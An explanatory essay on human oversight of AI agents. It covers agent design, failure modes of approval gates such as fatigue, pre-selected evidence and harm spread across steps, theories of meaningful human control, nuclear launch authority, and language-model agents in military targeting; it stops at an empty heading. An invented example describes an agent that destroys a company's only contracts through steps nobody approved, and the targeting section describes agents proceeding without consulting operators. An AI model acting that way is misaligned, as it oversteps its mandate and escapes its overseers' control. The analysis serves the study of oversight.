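# Human oversight of AI agents that act in chains of decisions

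## The argument from nuclear weapons, and what makes oversight meaningful

Human oversight of AI agents is people's supervision of AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, choosing actions and using tools without instructions for each step. Agents can write and run software, navigate websites, hand work to other agents or operate laboratory instruments. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* observed that the riskier the setting, the more people want a human to make the final decision. Researchers disagree about how much that safeguard is worth. One argument for doubting it compares agents with nuclear weapons. Using a nuclear weapon depends on a human decision, but an agent goes on making its own decisions after the human has decided.

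### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program trained to continue text. The model produces only text, and surrounding software, called a harness, turns some of that text into actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes the result as a loop. A person sets a goal. The model infers a next step, often as part of a longer plan, and the harness carries it out through a tool call, which is a structured request to another program, for example to search files, run a test or send a payment. The other program returns a result, called the observation, which the model uses to choose the next step. The loop repeats until the model treats the task as finished or the harness stops it.

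Zhu and Cai write the system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness, E is the environment in which the actions take effect, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. Each part can change independently, so a capable model may have no permission to act while a weak one has broad credentials. Permissions, approval requests and stopping rules are part of the harness, so people set them, or fail to, before the first step.

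In an invented case, a manager asks an agent to cut the company's data-storage bill by a third. The agent finds a large folder of scanned contracts and a second copy on an old rented server, so it tags the folder as a duplicate. Forty steps later, while working through server costs, it cancels the old server, which nobody has opened for a year, and the hosting firm wipes the disks. A clean-up rule that the company wrote long ago deletes the tagged folder after thirty days. Both copies of the contracts are then gone, although nobody asked for or approved their deletion.

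The chain here is the sequence of reasoning, decisions and actions that leads from the manager's instruction to the empty folder. The last copy is lost through a consequential action, meaning one whose effects are serious and hard or impossible to undo. A point of decision is the moment when a yes or no determines whether such an action happens. At least two steps in this chain, the tag and the cancellation, are points of decision, though neither looks like one.

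According to a Russian trade-press report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's coding agents now complete by themselves 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The share varies widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for code that serves models to users. OpenAI warned that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved, so the rise does not measure the agents' ability alone.

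Independent measurement also has problems. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses software tasks, and Zhu and Cai object to reading too much into the method. The tasks are comparatively clean, a 50% success rate is too low for most deployments, and human completion time is used as a proxy for difficulty. The time horizon is not how long someone can safely leave an agent unattended. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noisy human timings would change the best models' time horizons by perhaps 30%, but could not rule out anything from zero to 60%.

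*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR staff published in November, added longer and more open-ended tasks. The models did worse where success depended on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. This weakness matters for oversight because whether an action is what the user meant is often a question of judgement, with no automatic test to answer it.

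### The premises

The best-known proponent of the nuclear contrast is Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks. In 2023 he told a London audience that "Atom bombs could not make decisions" and that a human decided to bomb Hiroshima (Fortune, 2023). In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about the book, he describes the difference as one between a tool and an agent. The inventors of an atom bomb decide which cities to bomb, but with AI, "the AI starts to make the decisions". His essay *Artificial Intelligence* adds that nuclear technology posed one threat that everybody could picture, while AI creates hundreds of scenarios, many of them hard to imagine.

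Harari does not explain in these statements what made the nuclear decision controllable, or how many small machine decisions could defeat a person's authority. The following list is therefore a reconstruction of the full argument that combines his contrast with points that writers on oversight make separately.

1. A nuclear weapon is inert until a person decides to use it.
2. That decision is rare, people can identify when it falls and who makes it, and procedures stand in front of it.
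3. An agent's effects arise from many small decisions, most of which no person sees.
4. A person may therefore hold formal authority over an agent without controlling the outcome.

The first premise is true of the bomb, but it distinguishes the bomb from an AI agent less than Harari's phrasing suggests. An agent also does nothing until someone supplies a goal, tools and permissions. However, an order to launch fixes the weapon, the target and, roughly, the effect, while an instruction to cut the storage bill fixes only the aim and leaves the agent to choose the means. Mallory Stewart, a former US assistant secretary of state for arms control, described another difference in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* She said that nuclear programmes change but the underlying capacity of the system does not evolve, whereas with AI it does. Someone who learned last year how an agent carries out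 a given instruction may therefore be wrong about how its successor will.

The second premise is about institutions that states built and could dismantle. Historically, the human in the loop of nuclear command checked what the warning and communication systems reported, dealt with faults and made the launch decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports that US defence legislation for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop, and that presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a launch. The two-person rule, and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov's choice not to recommend retaliation, which Brookings describes, also involve identifiable people at a known post.

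But a person who must approve an order may not know what is in it. In a 1999 speech quoted by Angry Planet, General George Lee Butler, the last head of the US Strategic Air Command, described a war plan with 12,500 targets. Different groups had each handled a section. Butler set out to examine every target and doubted that anyone had done so before him. A president who approved such a plan would have approved thousands of choices that others had made. The premise holds far better for the final order than for its contents.

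There is now some evidence of scale for the third premise. According to OpenAI, its researchers each ran 5.7 "agent workdays" a day in October, and more than two thirds of them kept at least four agents running at once. An agent workday is eight hours of continuous AI work, so each researcher had close to 46 hours of activity to follow every day and cannot have been watching most of it.

The conclusion also implies that whoever holds the formal authority may absorb the blame when a complex automated system malfunctions. The Straits Times column describes this using the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone".

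### Two hundred steps

The more steps an agent takes, the less likely it is that all of them stay within the user's intent. Suppose each step does so with probability 0.99, independently of the others. Over 200 steps, the agent would stay within intent throughout in about 13% of runs (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134), compared with 82% over 20 steps. To reach 90% over 200 steps, it could deviate on only about one step in 1,900.

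Without the independence assumption, a 0.99 chance of getting each step right is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 0 to 99%. If the agent misreads the instruction at the outset in 1% of runs and gets every later step wrong, but makes no errors in the other runs, 99% of runs succeed. If the same number of errors is spread as evenly as possible, two to a run, no run succeeds. In practice, one step affects the next. A mistake can feed false observations into every later step, or a failed test can lead the agent to correct itself.

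The source of the errors also determines which kind of checking helps. If most of them start with a misread instruction, a person who reviews the plan before the first action can prevent most of the damage. If the errors are independent of one another, only checks during the task will help. A person who examined all 200 steps and caught nine in ten deviations would raise the share of clean runs from 13% to 82%, but would have to make 200 decisions per task.

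The calculation makes two further simplifications, one that can overstate the danger and one that can understate it. It counts both a badly named file and a wiped server as deviations, so it doesn't show how many of the other 87% of runs do any harm. It also treats a run as safe whenever each step is safe, which the lost contracts contradict.

### Five ways control can fail

People arrange oversight in two basic ways. With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The first arrangement needs approval gates, which are points in the chain where the agent must stop until a reviewer gives permission. The reviewer is a person, though some designs give that job to another AI system. Control can break down under either arrangement, for different reasons.

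The simplest way oversight fails is that an action doesn't require approval. Whoever configured the storage agent may have required approval for deleting files but not for cancelling a rental. Designers require approval for the dangers they foresee, and an agent that is free to choose its means can produce the same effect through an action they didn't cover.

Oversight can also fail because the reviewer at a gate is inattentive. Part of the cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. In an experiment at Volvo Cars mentioned by The Straits Times, almost 30% of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is rational to pay less attention to a system that is usually right, and that a long run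 without bad consequences teaches carelessness. Laziness is therefore a poor explanation for such results. A separate cause is approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests accumulate. It depends on the number of requests, not on the reviewer's opinion of the machine, so an organisation that adds gates to improve oversight can make it worse. Approval rates have been measured for coding agents, which may ask a developer for permission many times a day.

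Even an alert reviewer can make a bad decision when the evidence is pre-selected. An agent that asks for approval usually also writes the summary the person uses to decide. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a pair of essays from the US National Defense University, reports that in early military uses of AI for intelligence and surveillance, the machine's selection of options narrowed what people saw as their choices before any human review began. A reviewer in that position can still reject what is presented but does not see the alternatives that were left out.

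Sometimes the harm is spread over steps that each look harmless, as with the contracts. A reviewer may then miss it even after reading every word of an honest and complete summary. Approving the tag and approving the cancellation were each reasonable. To catch the problem, someone had to consider both together, along with a clean-up rule that appeared in neither request. Approval gates that present one action at a time are badly suited to catching this kind of harm, however many there are.

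Finally, events may move too fast for a person to intervene. Sterz and colleagues give the extreme case of an override that is available for only a split second, which is too short for a person to press the button. The risk is greater for a human on the loop, because the system does not wait for approval. An approval gate pauses the agent, but it cannot stop an incoming missile or a falling market, and that time pressure pushes reviewers to approve quickly.

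### What it takes to be in control

An influential account of what oversight requires beyond a person's presence at a gate comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and many governments had demanded "meaningful human control" over such weapons without a worked-out theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, with two necessary conditions for such control.

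They call one condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It meets this condition only if it would have behaved differently had the reasons or facts been different. Good results do not prove that it would have. In one of their examples, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but researchers then noticed that it was responding to snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The storage agent has a similar defect. It responded to the fact that there were two copies, but the company kept the folder so that it would not lose its contracts.

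Tracing, the other condition, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody is in control of a weapon, although nobody intends to misuse it. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are accountable for its use, while the commanders accept that they are accountable but overestimate what the weapon can do.

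Neither condition requires a person at the moment of action, which gives a reason to doubt the step from premise 3 to premise 4. Some legal scholars and ethicists insist that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others reply that commanders keep control if they follow a proper targeting procedure when they choose to deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the second group that control can work at a distance, and even through the surroundings. For example, a city can keep a self-driving car under control by giving it a separate lane, where it never meets a cyclist. But they doubt that commanders currently understand the weapons well enough. An agent's 140th step may therefore have been under human control even if nobody saw it, because someone may have limited in advance what any step could do. But that person must have foreseen the possible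 effects, which is harder for an agent with general tools and an open-ended goal than for a car in its own lane.

The paper acknowledges that control in this sense does not guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions. The account also leaves open whose reasons count.

Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, ask when a particular person is effective in overseeing a system, which is a narrower question and easier to apply to a case. They use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They define the person as effective if and only if four conditions hold.

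Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives them no such power, and neither does a right to object if the organisation ignores objections by default. Such options have been called "pseudo-options". *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseers and a drone crash, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less connected to the outcome and less knowledgeable. This is evidence about feelings, but it suggests that taking away a person's power can also weaken their understanding of the facts.

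Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would lead to. Self-control means being able to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Someone who is severely sleep-deprived lacks it, and so does someone whose task is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job. Malice is the obvious obstacle, though ordinary incentives may be the more common one. A recruiter who must both hire the best candidates and guard against unfair rankings has aims that can conflict, and a reviewer who has to file a report after every override has a reason not to override.

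The first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so the definition requires responsibility plus fitting intentions. The definition explains why the crumple zone is wrong, since the person there takes the blame without meeting one of the conditions that would make it fair. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions with advice on designing the overseer's job, on the grounds that satisfying work makes the right intentions more likely.

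Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence on whether real reviewers can meet these conditions as mixed. Operators have caught errors by automated systems, and training has helped some of them do so. But critics, Green in particular, find no reliable proof that people and machines together decide better than either alone. It is also ironic to appoint as overseers the people whose mistakes the system was bought to avoid. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not settle how much is enough for a given risk.

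The five failures damage different conditions. A missing gate or an event that moves too fast takes away power. Pre-selected evidence and scattered harm take away knowledge, and haste can do so too. Inattention is first a loss of self-control, but in a reviewer who has stopped caring it becomes a failure of intention. Oversight of an agent, or of a weapon, is meaningful to the extent that the answer to each of these questions is yes:

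1. **Power to change the outcome.** Could the person have prevented or altered the consequential action in the time available, and would the system or the organisation have obeyed?
2. **Access to the relevant facts.** Did the person know enough about what had happened, what would follow and what else was possible, including anything that a machine's selection had left out?
3. **Fitness to judge.** Was the person attentive, rested and free enough to reach a decision and carry it through?
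4. **Intention to do the job.** Did the person mean to prevent harm, and did the role leave room for that aim?

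## Nuclear launch: how far people controlled the decision

Harari uses Hiroshima as an example of a human decision, but it is hard to tell from the documents of 1945 who made it. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of US launch authority, traces how the order came about. The first memo President Truman read about the bomb, in April 1945, treated its use against Japan as settled. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, drafted the directive in July, and the Secretary of War and the Army's Chief of Staff approved it. It ordered the air force to bomb one of four cities once the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. Truman could have stopped this but did not, and Groves later described the president's part as "one of noninterference". The field commander had some choice of city and day, and the bombing of Nagasaki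 needed no new order.

Presidential control began the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves reported in a memo that a third bomb would soon be ready, and the Chief of Staff wrote on it that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that he could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people. In the summer of 1948, he told his defence secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb, and later that year the National Security Council made presidential control general policy. The codes, locks and paired crews now in use came later, and they control what happens after the president's decision far more tightly than the decision itself.

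### From warning to launch

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, but other people begin shaping the choice years earlier. Officials draft the president's written guidance, planners match weapons to targets, and lawyers check the resulting options against the law of armed conflict. A military aide follows the president everywhere, carrying the options in a briefcase. Jimmy Carter complained that the plans were too dense to use in a hurry, so planners cut them down to a list that a later aide likened to a "Denny's breakfast menu". A president who dislikes the list can ask for something else, but in a crisis Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, has time to put together only small new strikes.

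Knight-Boyle describes what would follow if an enemy launched missiles. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once and send the data to command centres in Colorado, in Nebraska and at the Pentagon. Ground radars can detect the missiles about ten minutes after launch. Officers compare the two sets of data because the sensors rely on different physical principles, so a single fault is unlikely to cause false readings in both. Warning teams state how confident they are that the attack is real. Increasingly senior officials then join a conference call. The president normally joins last, but would join immediately if the attack appeared massive.

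The president hears the assessment and the options, and may consult anyone or nobody. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine close to the coast perhaps half as long, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some analysts estimate that this leaves the president less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having "Six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope". The president can also wait, since bombers can take off early and submarines might survive an attack, though missiles in silos might not. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina argue that this vulnerability pushes presidents towards launching before they know whether the warning is true.

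To give the order, the president reads out a code from a card nicknamed the "biscuit". The code proves who is speaking but does not unlock any weapon. Officers at the Pentagon then turn the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the strike plan, the launch time, codes that show the message is genuine and codes that unlock the missiles. They could send it within a minute. Launch crews open a safe and compare the codes in the message with their own. Missiles on land can take off two minutes after the crews receive the order, and missiles on submarines after about 15, and nobody can recall them after launch.

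### Two people for the launch, one for the decision

The crews work under the two-person rule. The U.S. Air Force says the rule is meant to ensure that a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect or unauthorised act on a nuclear weapon. Units mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Equipment design can also enforce the rule. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, gives the example of the Titan II missile, which launched only if two keys were turned at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

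The two-person rule protects against a launch by one person acting alone, but it gives one officer little power to prevent a launch. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and each crew "votes" to launch by turning its keys. Knight-Boyle points out that because two votes are enough, the missiles would still launch if both officers in three of the crews refused.

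Permissive action links, which are coded locks on the weapon itself, add a barrier that does not depend on anybody's attention. Around 1960, US inspectors visiting NATO bases in Europe found allied aircraft on the runway with American nuclear bombs on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of US control was a young sentry with a rifle. President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out four possible purposes for them, each technically harder than the one before:

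1. stop a disturbed individual;
2. meet the legal and political requirements of US control;
3. prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat;
4. make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought the locks then available would probably stop an individual acting alone and would deter unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons. Protection against seizure required a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. The Department of Defense manual chapter *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes systems of this kind, which may detect tampering and disable critical parts of the warhead.

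A lock controls only people who do not have the code. Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold the combination, including the American officer guarding the weapon, in which case control would be no tighter than before. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later claimed that for years the unlock code at US silos was eight zeros, which the Air Force has denied. According to Knight-Boyle, submarine crews' technical ability to launch without outside codes if they lost contact with the national command was not completely removed until 1997.

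These safeguards had to serve two conflicting aims. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that a weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never otherwise. But every extra barrier against a wrongful launch could also block an authorised one. In its directive *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), the department defined "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, and added that the word "does not imply absolute assurance".

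The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Defenders of this arrangement cite the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Truman kept the decision to himself to stop generals from using the bomb too readily, but the main practical argument since the Cold War has been speed, because requiring a second person's consent could delay retaliation, or block it if that person were dead or out of reach. Past reforms therefore dealt with launches that the president had not authorised. Current proposals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, aim instead to prevent an unwise first strike that the president has authorised.

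The remaining check is the law, which requires officers to obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning to ask for a nuclear strike, he would have asked what was happening and whether vital national interests were at stake. With no missiles on the way, there would be time for that conversation. But the check depends on a few senior officers. A crew in a bunker receives a plan and codes but no explanation for the order, so it has no basis for judging whether the order is lawful. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, was not very worried about a president who "went crazy" in peacetime, but he saw much less protection against one who was erratic during a war, when it is easier to argue that a strike is lawful.

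Officials have twice tried informally to add a second person to the launch decision. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told commanders to check with him or the secretary of state if President Nixon ordered a launch. In the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a similar request, asking officers to call him. Neither instruction would have bound the officers who received it.

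### When the leader did not have to decide

For part of the Cold War, US forces could use nuclear weapons in some circumstances without a presidential decision at the time. Eisenhower's advisers feared that an attack could arrive before anyone reached the president, since early warning barely existed and communications were poor. In 1956 Eisenhower gave air defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. In 1959 he approved further instructions allowing certain commanders to respond to a major attack with nuclear weapons if they could not contact him or had no time to do so. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned in 1961 that a commander facing "a substantial Russian military action" could start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

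Another set of standing orders, codenamed Furtherance, provided between 1957 and 1968 for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The orders applied even to a conventional attack, and China would have been a target whether or not it had taken part. President Johnson changed the orders in October 1968 on the unanimous advice of his advisers. Later governments withdrew the remaining advance permissions, the last formal one apparently in 1992. Better warning and communications had made them less necessary, and Kehler says officials gradually concluded that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

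In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand" in the West, which was meant to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. According to former Soviet officers, the leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the system could not reach the General Staff, authority would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers had also considered a version without the crew. Accounts differ on how much discretion the crew had, and most of what outsiders know comes from a few insiders.

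Perimeter could be defended as a restraint, because a leader who was sure of retaliation had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But it also shows that the person who controls a nuclear decision may make it long before the launch, by setting the conditions under which another person or a machine will act. Giving instructions to an AI agent is more like setting those conditions than like deciding whether to strike each city.

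### False alarms

The case for keeping people in the sequence rests largely on occasions when warning systems gave false alarms. On 9 November 1979, US warning screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training tape had somehow been loaded into a live computer. Officers contacted the stations that ran the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made screens show incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had again detected no attack.

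*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that an AI system integrating all the warning data in 1979 would almost certainly have reported a real attack. A realistic training tape contains what the sensors would show in a real attack, so a system has to look outside that data to recognise the error. Software could do this too if engineers designed it to query the sensors directly, but somebody would have had to foresee the need for that check, whereas the officers in 1979 could improvise one.

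The Soviet warning system failed in a different way on the night of 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the country's new early-warning satellites. Relations with the United States were exceptionally tense after Soviet fighters shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board less than four weeks earlier. Shortly after midnight, the system reported that a missile had been launched from a base in the United States. It then reported four more and rated the information as highly reliable.

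Petrov had several reasons, independent of the alarm itself, to doubt it. He had learned that a US first strike would involve a huge number of missiles at once, so an attack with only five made little sense. He knew the satellite system well and thought it had gone into service before it was ready. Staff watching the satellite's visual images could not see a missile's exhaust plume. Ground radars had not detected anything either, but this was weak evidence because the missiles might still have been beyond their horizon.

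Petrov's job was to tell his superiors what the system had detected and whether he believed it, and they would have informed the military and political leadership. He did not have a launch button. He reported the warning as a false alarm while it was still active, then had to wait to find out whether he was right. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

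The people above Petrov might also have prevented a nuclear war, by waiting for the radars or by doubting a strike of five missiles for the same reasons he did. Accounts that credit him alone leave them out. But he kept a false confirmation out of a process in which they would have had only minutes, and he could do it because he knew things that the warning system did not take into account. This is good evidence for having a person with independent knowledge between a sensor and a decision.

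It is much weaker evidence that people can be relied on to make the right choice. Petrov later said he had thought the odds were about even. He also said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to follow orders, and he doubted they would have done the same. His main argument could also have been wrong, since an attacker might fire a few missiles first to destroy the leadership. If an officer had believed a false alarm and a war had followed, few people would be left to study the case, so the surviving record contains only alarms that ended well. It cannot show how often human judgement would succeed.

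### Promises to keep a human in the loop

Nuclear-armed states have since made several statements about human control, but the statements do not all cover the same part of the sequence. In a joint UN working paper in 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States said they would keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, which covers information given to the leader as well as the launch. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that the text does not mention AI. Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, adds that similar language appeared in the draft of a US-led declaration on military AI but not in the final version.

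On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not publicly supported this before, but the statement is not binding and does not mention the information on which that decision is based. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, which is also not binding. The United States and Russia opposed it. War on the Rocks described the change since 2024 as "modest progress" towards agreement on human control.

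A state could keep all these promises and still leave the human with little to do. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical chain in which AI systems process the satellite and radar data, assess the threat and send the leader a high-confidence recommendation. A human is still in the loop because the leader says yes or no, but the leader has no other source of information to help resist automation bias. The process would no longer include people at the screens, like Petrov's colleagues, or someone who could telephone a radar station.

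Shanahan thinks the problem could also begin outside nuclear command. An AI system that analyses drone footage, or a language model that summarises intelligence, may contribute to one report, which then contributes to another. By the time the material reaches a leader, nobody may know that AI was involved. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The Arms Control Association proposes a firmer barrier: states would separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorise launch, and a person would have to carry the output of one to the other. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems, but the Arms Control Association had said a year earlier that the major powers were already installing AI decision support in them. Outsiders can do little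 to check because governments do not publish how they use AI in nuclear command.

Verification is also why a treaty would be difficult. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but an inspector cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code running on it.

Others think that fears of AI starting a nuclear war are overstated. AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to hand a launch decision to a machine, now or later, so we can learn little about how a war would begin from experiments in which language models play national leaders. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* calls the idea of giving launch codes to a chatbot a caricature, because nobody has seriously proposed it. Some analysts add that a president would be unlikely to treat an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack, with or without AI.

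This argument is persuasive about a deliberate transfer of the decision to AI in normal times. It is less reassuring about a government that fears losing its leadership in a first strike, since Furtherance and Perimeter both came from that fear. AI Frontiers, one of the sceptics, still expects AI to make war between humans more likely by encouraging arms races, contributing to miscalculation and speeding up events. It therefore differs from Shanahan mostly in emphasis, because both place the danger in what people decide after AI has affected their situation.

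### Where the control came from

The four conditions for meaningful oversight give different results for different people in the sequence.

| Person | Power to change the outcome | Access to the facts | Fitness to judge | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President warned of an attack | Full, until launch | Depends on a few sensors and advisers | Poor, with minutes to decide | Must weigh avoiding a mistaken war against losing weapons |
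| President considering a first strike | Full, unless officers refuse an unlawful order | Potentially good, as there is time to ask | Depends on the person | Nobody else has to approve it |
| Missile crew | Small, as two of five crews suffice | Almost none about the reason | Trained for the procedure | The role is to carry out valid orders |
| Petrov in 1983 | Indirect, through his report | Good, from knowledge outside the system | Under great stress, but able to reason | Wanted to avoid a false report |

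The person with the most power is often badly placed to use it, and the people who see the evidence best can only advise. Control was more secure than this suggests because it did not depend on one well-informed person. Nuclear alarms were rare enough that many people could give each one their full attention, so approval fatigue was not a problem. Locks worked even when people were careless, as long as the codes were kept elsewhere. With separate staff and sensors, people could discover errors that one screen could not reveal.

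Most of the system also defaulted to not launching if a message did not arrive, a code did not match or an officer was unsure. Many faults therefore stopped the process by themselves, so people did not have to notice every fault in time to intervene. Furtherance and Perimeter reversed this default, because silence from the leadership during an attack could become a reason to launch.

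## Military targeting: deciding on evidence that an AI agent has selected

An officer who approves an air strike rarely sees the target and relies on a report that other people have put together from drone video, intercepted calls and informants' accounts. Armed forces call the sequence from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result the kill chain. Software has sorted some of the data in this chain for years. If an AI agent takes over the sorting, a person may still decide on every strike, but using evidence that the agent has selected.

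*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the fullest argument that this would leave the person's decision with little value. Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, objects to armed forces using agents built around language models for data fusion, intelligence analysis and battle management in lethal operations. She does not object to all military AI, or even to all military agents.

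### What the agent would decide

Data fusion means combining sensor and intelligence reports into one picture. The reports arrive at different rates, their reliability varies with the conditions, and they often conflict. For example, a radar may measure a speed of 45 mph while a camera measures 38, and a person or program has to judge whether the sensors detected one vehicle or two. Older software relies on rules that engineers write for each pair of sensors, and it filters the data by goals they set in advance, such as raising an alert when an object crosses a perimeter.

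An agent could accept a new goal in ordinary language during an operation. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says a hostage may be on one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent searches every feed, finds that three cameras picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothing, and gives a probable answer with its reasoning.

Davidovic's model for such a system is Lattice, a product of the US defence company Anduril. Lattice connects sensors and weapons, ranks the incoming data, recommends actions and passes tasks to drones and other equipment. She says there is no public evidence that it has a language-model agent at its core, so her case is about what a system like Lattice would become with one. She has reasons to expect this. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the US defence department promises work on agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution",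 and its innovation unit has offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. These plans do not show how any army currently chooses its targets.

She identifies four features that make agents attractive for this work, and argues that each one moves a judgement from people to the system.

**Initiative.** An agent can act without consulting its operator. If the evidence about a possible target is weak, it can send another drone, try a different analysis or compare the case with earlier ones. It also judges whether the evidence is good enough or a person should be asked. An older system would consult the operator whenever its confidence fell below a fixed level. But an agent might recall that tree shade changed the colour of this type of vehicle last time, and go ahead with less confidence, without the operator learning that there had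 been a question to consider.

Davidovic adds that even explicit rules about when to consult a person would be subject to the language model's interpretation. This is true of rules written into the model's instructions, but the harness can enforce a rule whatever the model concludes, because ordinary software can block a target until an operator enters a code. Davidovic seems to accept this, since her recommendations include control software that no language model interprets. However, engineers can only enforce a rule this way if they can specify exactly when it applies. They can do that for a rule that applies whenever a weapon is about to be assigned, but not for one that applies whenever the evidence is ambiguous.

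Agents can interpret material that has no standard format, such as radio transcripts and patrol notes. Suppose a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol describes "a small convoy", and an intercepted request for fuel suggests a different number. Older software might average the figures or discard some of them. An agent might conclude that the mismatch is significant. The agent is then deciding what the reports mean, and because the model is opaque, the user cannot easily tell whether the conclusion is justified.

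An agent given the order "maintain air superiority over sector 7" might set its own sub-goals, such as surveillance, threat identification and coordinating interceptors, then reorder them when a new radar track appears. The agent thus decides what the commander's aim requires and which part of it matters most at the moment.

An agent's memory changes as it operates, and it can use what it recorded earlier to interpret new data. For example, it may raise the threat rating of an area it rated low six hours ago because a new radar pattern resembles one that preceded an ambush. Two situations that look the same to an observer can therefore lead to different results, and the observer may be unable to tell whether the agent knew more or made a mistake.

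### A minimum condition for human judgement

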